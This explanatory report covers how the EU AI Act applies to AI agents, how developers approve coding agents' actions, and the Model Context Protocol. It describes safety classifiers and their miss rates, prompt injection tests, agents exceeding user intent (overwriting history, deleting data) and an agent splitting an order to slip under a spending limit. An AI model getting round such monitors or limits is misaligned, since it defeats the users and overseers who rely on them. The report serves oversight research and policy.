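None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The law presumes that a system that conforms to the standards meets the corresponding requirements, which makes compliance easier. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard has been published, on quality management for providers.

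Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This could let an agent launched in November 2027 avoid the duties for some time. But providers change agents often, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change. It is less clear whether adding a tool would.

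National authorities will supervise most deployers. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, of systems made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on. The AI Office can demand access to these systems, inspect their providers' premises and impose fines. A company that buys an agent from a model developer would therefore usually answer to its national authority, while the developer would answer to the AI Office.

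### A recruitment agent as a test

Suppose an employer buys an agent from a software vendor to screen 400 job applications. Recruitment is on the list, so the agent is high-risk. The vendor is its provider and the employer is its deployer. For each application, the agent reads the CV, looks up a professional profile and assigns a score, for a total of 1,200 steps. It then invites 50 applicants to interview and sends rejections to the other 350.

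The Act's definition of an AI system refers to outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. Under this definition, the scores and the letters are outputs, and each search query might be too. Checking every step for 20 seconds would take the overseer six hours and 40 minutes, which removes most of the benefit of using an agent. But an overseer who reviews only the 50 invitations would miss a qualified applicant whom the agent rejected after confusing them with somebody else. Article 14 doesn't specify which outputs the overseer must be able to review, but the most sensible reading is probably that they include anything that affects an applicant, including all 350 rejections.

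Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can at each decision point. They also doubt that reviewing outputs alone catches errors reliably. Their criticism applies to the employer's case, but Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider could not defend a system by showing only that someone was nominally in charge of it.

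The provider can make the overseer's job easier by having the agent hold all its letters until the run ends. A person can then reverse a rejection before anyone receives it, and the stop button has a clear safe state in which no letters have been sent. If the agent sends each letter immediately, stopping it halfway leaves some applicants rejected and others unassessed. The employer could still write to the rejected applicants again, but that would correct the decision after it took effect rather than override it.

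The agent might later start using a service that infers personality from video interviews. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If the vendor assessed the agent with this service in advance, that assessment still holds. If the employer connected the service itself, the employer may become the provider of the modified system and have to carry out a new assessment.

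Responsibility is difficult to assign when an agent finds and connects the service without anyone deciding that it should. The Act attributes modifications to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party, and an agent is none of these. An authority could reasonably hold the vendor responsible for failing to restrict the agent's tools, or the employer for permitting open-ended access. Article 12 requires logs that would help reveal the change. The safest course for both companies is to fix a list of permitted tools, though this gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents useful.

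**Delegation.** The recruitment agent might instead pass qualification checks to another firm's agent. That firm is responsible for its own agent as provider, deployer or both. The employer is still the deployer of the recruitment agent, but it is doubtful whether it uses the second agent "under its authority", since it can't change that agent's settings and its stop button works only on the recruitment agent. The employer's duty to keep logs covers only the records it controls.

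The Commission's draft approach treats linked agents as one system, which makes it harder to hide a high-risk use by splitting it among them. But it leaves open who is the provider of a combination that no single company designed. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of the tools, services and components it integrates, apart from some free and open-source ones. The European Parliament and Council made breaches of this duty subject to possible fines. A vendor can comply if it chooses the tool that checks applicants' qualifications before launch, but it can't easily do so if its agent selects a new tool for each applicant.

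### Ordering stock is not a high-risk use

Annex III doesn't cover buying coffee for a shop. Its entry on critical infrastructure concerns systems such as water, gas, electricity and road traffic, and its entry on credit scoring concerns natural persons. If the purchasing agent checked a supplier's finances, it would still fall outside the list if the supplier was a company. Even for a sole trader, the European Commission doesn't regard a credit score based only on business data as an evaluation of a natural person. The agent would fall within the list if the retailer also used it to allocate shifts according to individual employees' performance.

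A retailer in the EU that used an agent only for restocking would therefore have no duty under the Act to appoint an overseer, install a stop button or keep logs. It would still have to support its staff's AI literacy and obey the Act's prohibitions, for example on harmful manipulation. Since August 2026, providers have also had to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty could apply if the agent emailed a salesperson at the supplier, but not if it exchanged messages with the supplier's agent.

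If the retailer used a general-purpose agent whose vendor had not excluded high-risk uses, the draft guidelines would classify the agent as high-risk even if it only ordered coffee. Article 26 applies to deployers of high-risk systems, so on a literal reading the retailer would need a trained person to oversee those orders. A regulator would have little reason to insist on this, but the retailer might prefer a vendor with clearer documentation.

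High-risk status would not necessarily have stopped the third order. Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a $2,000 overspend on coffee threatens none of these. An overseer would have been able to stop the agent, but the Act would not have required a limit on its total spending.

### Whether the Act's categories fit agents

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a published answer to a common question, the European Commission says that agents are not a separate category under the Act, but that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are sufficient to cover them. The law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) took this as confirmation that agents are fully within the Act. However, the Commission describes its regulatory considerations on agents as preliminary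 and is seeking outside technical help to evaluate the safety and security of agents.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had questioned an earlier version of this position, warning that the Act's definition might not capture the autonomous actions of agents (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). This worry seems overstated, because the definition expressly allows for varying levels of autonomy, and its open-ended list of outputs includes decisions that influence virtual environments. An order that an agent sends to a supplier clearly falls within the definition.

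The Act also applies to agents through the models they run on. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. The provider of such a model must assess and manage its risks, including those from its use in agents. These duties don't depend on Annex III, but they fall on the model's developer, who can't know a particular retailer's budget.

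Other laws fill some of the gaps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists data protection, cybersecurity and product liability rules among those that can apply to agents alongside the AI Act. The law firm Steptoe, in *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law*, also describes overlapping instruments with no dedicated regime for agents. It adds that decentralised, adaptive systems strain liability rules that assume clearly defined roles.

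This objection about roles is stronger than the one about definitions, as the recruitment agent shows. The Act works reasonably well when one vendor sells one employer a system with a stable purpose and a known set of tools. How it applies becomes uncertain when the agent changes its own tools or picks its own counterparties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls the wider problem a "legal attribution gap". It argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

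Blycha and colleagues propose registering agents and tying each one to a legal person. The gap this would address looks narrower when only one organisation is involved. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case they cite, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But that case involved one company and one chatbot, and tracing a loss through several firms' agents would be much harder.

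The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, and said in May that it was preparing those on Article 25. These could clarify who becomes the provider when an agent acquires a tool or delegates a task. Adding restocking to the list in Annex III would take a separate legal act, and the Commission can extend the list only within its eight existing areas and only for uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. The retailer's purchasing agent is therefore likely to stay outside it.

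## Human approval of coding agents' actions

A coding agent reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands, such as tests. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that agents made through Anthropic's public API in late 2025 and early 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Developers therefore have more practice than most people at approving agents' actions, and the companies have records of how developers do this.

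Those records matter for any governance framework that relies on human oversight. IMDA wants a person to approve an agent's irreversible actions, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Neither measure helps much if the person reviews a bad action and approves it.

### How permission prompts work

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent's model produces a command to install a missing package. Before running the command, the harness checks it against the developer's permission settings. If the settings don't allow it, the harness pauses and displays the command. The developer can approve it once, tell the harness to stop asking about commands of that kind, or reject it. After a rejection, the agent may try something else.

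Both products offer settings that range from frequent human approval to none.

| Who decides | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Manual mode asks before every file change and command | Default mode lets the agent work inside a sandbox and asks before it acts outside |
| Software | Auto mode has a second model review actions that could do harm | Auto-review has a separate agent review requests to act outside the sandbox |
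| Nobody | Bypass mode skips the prompts | Full Access mode removes the sandbox and the prompts |

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, manual approval was the default (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August, it made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans. By 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). New users who want to approve each action themselves now have to select manual approval.

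### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic's February study covered Claude Code users who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic defines a turn as the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it.

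Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the more and less experienced groups contain different people. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study was published must have averaged about five a day, so the figures partly reflect differences between enthusiasts and everyone else.

Anthropic also had a model classify tool calls made through its API. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where errors are probably harder to spot.

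Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover every command that runs Python, and an agent that can run any Python script can do almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who use Codex.

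An approval rate of 97% matches one of IMDA's signs of rubber-stamping, but it doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But this is weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous command, since a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

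Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when a coding agent asks for permission. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

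The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias, by contrast, can affect even the first request if the reviewer already trusts the system. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since testers who clicked through quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner. It also doesn't explain why most testers missed the command early on. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so a developer protecting a real project would probably do better.

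Independent evidence also suggests that users review agents' actions inconsistently. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, recruited through social media, referrals and the research platform Prolific. Of the seven kinds of action covered, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly less likely to often approve at least one kind of action without close review (61%, against 67% of the rest).

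Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, so the comparisons are more informative than the exact percentages.

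Some approval prompts contain too little information for even a careful user to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do.

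### Whether long use weakens oversight

Fatigue builds up within a session and presumably passes with rest. Mitchell and colleagues worry that long use of agents also gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An overseer has to know the work well, keep track of what the agent is doing and think critically about it. People maintain these abilities largely by doing the work themselves, and they get less practice once an agent does it. Because the agent seldom needs correcting, they also get used to approving. When a serious error occurs, they know less about the situation and are less skilled at dealing with it.

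The idea that better automation leaves people less prepared to take over from it goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator with the rare cases it can't handle. Without the routine work, the operator is out of practice when those cases arise.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains its models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the models may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. The worry is reasonable, but they present it as a possibility and don't show it happening.

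The evidence on agents themselves consists mostly of interviews and personal accounts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Interviews can't show how common such shortcuts are, or whether the same people were more careful a year earlier. Mitchell and colleagues also cite online posts by people who found supervising agents tedious.

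Other studies concern AI tools that aren't agents, used for tasks quite unlike approving shell commands. In an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity than people who wrote without one. An observational study of colonoscopies in several centres, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, raised the possibility that doctors lose skill after working with AI.

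Some experiments on older automation come closer to Bainbridge's problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found in 1995 that people who had relied on an automated system were slower to make decisions when it failed. M. L. Cummings and colleagues studied boredom and distraction in people supervising several unmanned vehicles.

None of these studies measured how well the same people oversaw agents before and after months of use, which is the evidence most needed to test the argument. The effect probably carries over from older automation, but nobody knows how large it is or how quickly it develops. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often is weak evidence against it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and they could keep doing both while getting worse at spotting a dangerous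 command.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that such policies ask people to do something that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and so give false reassurance about flawed systems. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Anthropic's experiment suggests that many companies would fail the same test if it applied to their permission prompts.

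### How much attention approval takes

Even a reviewer who never tires has limited time. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and each needs 30 seconds of review, reviewing one hour's actions takes 100 minutes. One person could review at most 120 actions an hour and would have no time for other work.

If a coding agent proposes 200 actions an hour and a person takes 30 seconds to review each one, an hour of the agent's work requires 100 minutes of review. An agent that must wait for a single reviewer's approval slows to 120 actions an hour. If the company adds a second reviewer, each spends 50 minutes of every hour on approvals. A lone reviewer who wanted to spend only 20 minutes an hour would have to decide on each action in six seconds, as many people probably do. If a developer runs three such agents at once, their actions require 300 minutes of review an hour.

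### Reviewing only consequential actions

People spend less time on approvals if agents ask about fewer actions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of OpenAI's internal use of Codex in which 9,280 of every 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 need approval. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions an hour would make about 14 requests, which would take seven minutes to review at 30 seconds each.

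Skipping approvals saves time, but it depends on the sandbox to contain any damage. According to OpenAI's documentation, routine actions inside the sandbox go ahead without review, so a reviewer wouldn't see the agent make a bad change to the project's own files. Developers can usually undo such a change if they have saved an earlier version. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that the approach works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

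Outside coding, the need for human approval can depend on an action's consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. Operator also required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email and refused some high-risk tasks.

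Letting users set their own permission rules may not work so well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, and another relied on automated review. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

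The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed every action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group. Yan compared whole designs, so it is unclear why these participants approved more than people who saw every action. Still, the result suggests that fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

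### Watching and interrupting

A person can watch the agent and stop it when something looks wrong, instead of approving actions in advance. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they worked this way. Anthropic holds that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but not necessarily approving every action. Its own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

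This shows that people can intervene less and still get good work from an agent, but not that they stop harmful actions in time. The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Fewer did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). A developer can correct a misunderstanding several minutes late with little harm, but an agent can delete a database in a moment.

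To interrupt an agent, someone also has to be watching it. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so a developer can easily stay at the screen for most turns. But Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes in January, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Some companies now run agents overnight. A developer could review a log in the morning, but only 20% of those surveyed said they logged or audited agents' actions.

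### Designing for attention

Better approval prompts might help people use their time well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found that the most informative displays accompany file edits and plans, while most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone. They also recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

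There is some evidence that what developers look at affects which actions they approve. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Careful developers may also be more likely to read diffs, which could explain the association.

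Experiments on other kinds of AI offer somewhat stronger support. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that requiring people to think before accepting an AI system's advice, for instance by first recording their own decision, could reduce over-reliance. But users may dislike such designs, and a company has little reason to make its agent less pleasant to use.

Mitchell and colleagues propose combining this kind of friction with breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also propose that deployers plant known errors for reviewers to catch, as airports insert images of prohibited items into baggage screeners' X-ray scans. Deployers would use the results to decide when a reviewer needs a break or more training.

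If a better prompt raises the review time from 30 seconds to a minute, reviewing 200 actions an hour takes 200 minutes of attention. At 14 requests an hour, the same change adds only seven minutes, so adding friction to approvals makes most sense after something else has cut the number of requests.

### Letting software screen actions first

Auto mode reduces the number of approval requests by having a second language model, the classifier, review actions in place of the user. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without review. Most other actions go to the classifier, which checks them quickly and then reasons more carefully about any it has flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try a safer approach.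 After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking the user.

In Anthropic's initial tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions by agents that Anthropic staff were using. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

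The screening blocked 89% of the dangerous commands used in the experiment with 1,053 testers, far more than the testers caught. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers had caught only six, so adding their judgment would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. This result comes from a company with an interest in the product, and the testers weren't protecting their own work, but these problems don't easily explain such a large gap.

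Evidence from ordinary use is less clear. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Screening also has to withstand prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against those models in bypass mode, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the screening. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval but wants more independent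 confirmation. One worry is a malicious software package whose instructions present a harmful download as a normal step before running the tests.

OpenAI reports similar benefits from Auto-review. Of the 720 requests in its illustrative breakdown, the reviewing agent approves 713 and rejects seven. Codex then finds a safer alternative for four of the seven and asks the user about the other three. In this example, an agent that takes 200 actions an hour would need a person's input about once every 17 hours. In synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions that overstepped the user's intent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. They note that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look benign, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing reviews its actions.

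Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible if such changes are a small share of all the agent's actions. For everything else, people now decide which screening software to trust and what rules to give it, instead of approving each action.

Screening might even have stopped the retailer's third coffee order. A classifier like Anthropic's could take into account the first two orders, which would be among the agent's earlier tool calls, and the $10,000 budget if the retailer had included it in the instructions. But the classifier could make a mistake, so a running total of spending would be safer.

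## The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools

Software that screens an agent's actions works inside the harness, before any request reaches a tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the format of the request and the tool's reply. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI, Amazon and Google later backed it. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and its maintainers described it in a Model Context Protocol post (2026) as the largest revision since launch.

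### Host, client and server

*Architecture* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol's specification, divides the work among three kinds of software. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as Claude Code, and it contains the harness. A server is a program that offers tools, for example to search a database or send an email. It may run on the user's computer or on another company's machines. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server.

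The host has most of the control. It selects which servers to connect to, enforces security policies, handles the user's consent and keeps the full conversation. A server receives only the information it needs for its task and can't see what the other servers are doing. This protects privacy by keeping a retailer's accounts, for example, from a weather service. It also means that a server can't use what the agent has done elsewhere to evaluate a request.

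### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the coffee supplier offers its ordering system as an MCP server, and the retailer's agent places an order by calling a tool. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the call would go roughly as follows.

1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools. The server returns two, one for checking prices and one for placing orders. Each comes with a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs it accepts. An order needs an item code, a number of cases and a delivery address.
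2. The host adds the descriptions to the model's input. The model's output names the ordering tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The host applies the retailer's own rules, such as holding any order above $5,000 for approval.
4. The client sends the server a structured message with the tool's name, the inputs and an ID number for the request. The message also gives the protocol version and the features that the client supports.
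5. The server checks the inputs, records the order and returns a confirmation. The host passes this to the model, and the agent continues.

The protocol defines the messages in this exchange but not the retailer's approval rule, which exists only in the host. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one.

The server can return two kinds of error. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. A problem with the order, such as a delivery date in the past, produces a message that the client should show to the model so it can correct the input and try again. This helps with simple mistakes but could undermine a spending limit. If the supplier's server rejected a $12,000 order as too large, the model might well split it into three orders of $4,000.

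### Where authorisation enters

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines an optional authorisation mechanism for servers that clients reach over the web. It builds on OAuth, the standard that lets people give one website access to their account on another without sharing a password. When a client first contacts a protected server, the server rejects the request and responds with where to get an access token. The client opens a browser window, somebody at the retailer signs in and agrees, and an authorisation server issues the token, which the client attaches to every later request. A token works only for the server named in it, and that server must not pass it on to another service.

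Each token has one or more scopes, which are labels for kinds of access, such as reading files or changing them. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server rejects the call and names the missing scope, and the client can then ask the person to grant it. The retailer could therefore let its agent check prices for a month before giving it permission to order.

A scope has no standard field for an amount of money or a period of time. The supplier could invent a scope for orders of up to $10,000 a week, but its own software would have to interpret the scope and add up each week's orders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes access control, which covers the data a system can reach, from action control, which covers what it may do at the moment it acts. MCP's scopes provide some action control, because a server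 can require one for a particular tool, but they don't cover limits that depend on earlier orders.

Consent may also be long out of date by the time the agent acts. Some authorisation servers issue refresh tokens that let a client obtain new access tokens without asking anyone, so an agent could still be ordering coffee months after a manager clicked "agree". The Model Context Protocol's roadmap (2026), updated in November, acknowledges that authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", while the caller is increasingly an agent whose user isn't present. The maintainers plan to standardise how agents identify themselves and how a helper agent receives narrower authority than its parent.

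None of this applies to servers on the user's own computer, which take their credentials from the environment they run in. According to documentation quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a local server runs with the permissions of the user's account. Unless something restricts the server further, it could read or delete any file that the user could.

### Elicitation and the duties of the host

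Elicitation lets a server interrupt a tool call to ask the user for information. The server returns a question instead of a result, and the client shows the question to the user, who can accept, decline or close the window. The client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires clients to make clear which server is asking. A server may use a form for ordinary questions, but for passwords and payment details it must send the user to a web page, so that these secrets never pass through the client or the model.

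The supplier's server could use elicitation to question the third coffee order, replying that it was the retailer's third in four minutes and asking whether to go ahead. But no rule obliges the server to ask, and it can ask only if the client has declared support for elicitation, which an overnight agent's client may not have done. The server also can't be sure that a person answered. The maintainers are still discussing a way to tell interactive clients from unattended agents. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) doesn't count elicitation as a route to human authority, and its comparison gives MCP one point out of 12.

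The specification marks each duty as required, recommended or optional, and most of those that involve a person are only recommended.

| Duty | Who has it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Check the inputs to every tool call | Server | Required |
| Control access and limit the rate of calls | Server | Required |
| Treat a server's claims about its tools' behaviour as unreliable, unless the server is trusted | Client | Required |
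| Give a person the ability to refuse tool calls | Host application | Recommended |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | Recommended |
| Show the user a tool's inputs before sending them | Client | Recommended |
| Use the protocol's own authorisation mechanism | Client and server | Optional |

The Model Context Protocol specification also sets out a broader principle that users must understand and explicitly consent to all data access and operations. Only the companies that build hosts can put this into practice. Bucknall and colleagues criticise the arrangement for leaving safety and privacy to developers and end users. For consent, though, it is hard to see an alternative, because a message format can't make an application display a prompt and a server can't detect what is on the user's screen. A greater weakness is that a host can follow every binding rule without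 ever asking for confirmation. The specification only recommends that users be able to refuse a call, which is much less than having them approve each one.

### Three valid coffee orders

All three of the retailer's $4,000 orders would be valid MCP calls, and nothing in the protocol records the weekly budget of $10,000, which together they exceed by $2,000. The server has to limit the rate of calls, but the specification doesn't set a rate, and three calls in four minutes would fall well within a limit meant to prevent overload. Every program in this example could pass the maintainers' tests for whether software follows the specification.

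The protocol doesn't link the orders to one another either. Under the July revision, each request is self-contained and MCP no longer has sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, has to issue a reference that the model includes in later calls. The supplier could cap each basket at $10,000, but the agent could open a second basket. The supplier would still have sales records showing three orders on one account, and could easily add them up if it had a reason to.

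A dropped connection could produce the extra orders. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) states that if the connection breaks while a server is responding, the client must send the request again with a new ID. If the supplier had already recorded the order, the repeated request would look like a new order. The supplier could prevent this by requiring the retailer's purchase number as an input and ignoring duplicates, but it would have to devise this safeguard itself.

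Even a careful supplier sees only its own sales. If the agent spent $4,000 with each of three suppliers, it would exceed the budget by the same $2,000, and no supplier's server could detect it. The host handles all three calls, so it is the natural place to keep a running total. Another option is a gateway, software that a company places between its agents and outside servers. The July revision makes gateways somewhat easier to build by letting a server mark an input for copying into the message's header, where a gateway can read it without opening the rest of the message. If the suppliers marked the order total, in whole cents because the header doesn't take decimal numbers, the retailer's gateway could add up the week's spending and block the third order.

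The retailer would have a reasonable record of what happened afterwards, because the token ties each order to its account and clients should name themselves in each request. Tracing the cause further back could take longer. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that one deployment may involve a user, a host, several clients and servers, authorisation servers and the services behind them, sometimes in different organisations. The July revision documents a common way to label requests so that these parties can match their logs, but they have to agree to use it.

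### How widely developers use MCP

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the most detailed count, covering tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub and the Smithery registry and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein removed duplicates and servers that no GitHub user had starred, then used a language model to check that each remaining entry was a real server with clearly defined tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

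Stein sorts tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools make up 36% of those published, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Downloads are a rough proxy for use. Download counts were available for 3,854 servers, and they record installations, not calls. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning might install the same server five times a week, and a company could call a remote server a million times without installing anything. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

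Software development accounts for 67% of MCP tools and 90% of the downloads, so a purchasing agent is still an unusual user. But payment companies such as PayPal and Stripe have published MCP servers, and Stein singles out financial transactions as a fast-growing area of potentially high-stakes actions. The share of new servers with visible signs of AI assistance also rose, from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

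Use of MCP has kept growing since. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that MCP's software development kits, which programmers use to build clients and servers, were being downloaded over 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year.

### The security record

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used search engines for internet-connected machines to find 7,973 live servers. About 41% of them let anyone use their tools without a credential, 29% relied on a fixed key or token, and 30% used OAuth. The 41% figure probably overstates the danger, because most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. However, one that a company had meant for internal use exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

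Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found a total of 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. In 96.6% of the servers, the flaws involved dynamic client registration, a feature that lets new clients register themselves automatically. This is convenient because hundreds of applications may need to connect to the same server. If a developer implements the feature badly, an attacker may be able to obtain credentials meant for someone else and, in some cases, take over the user's account.

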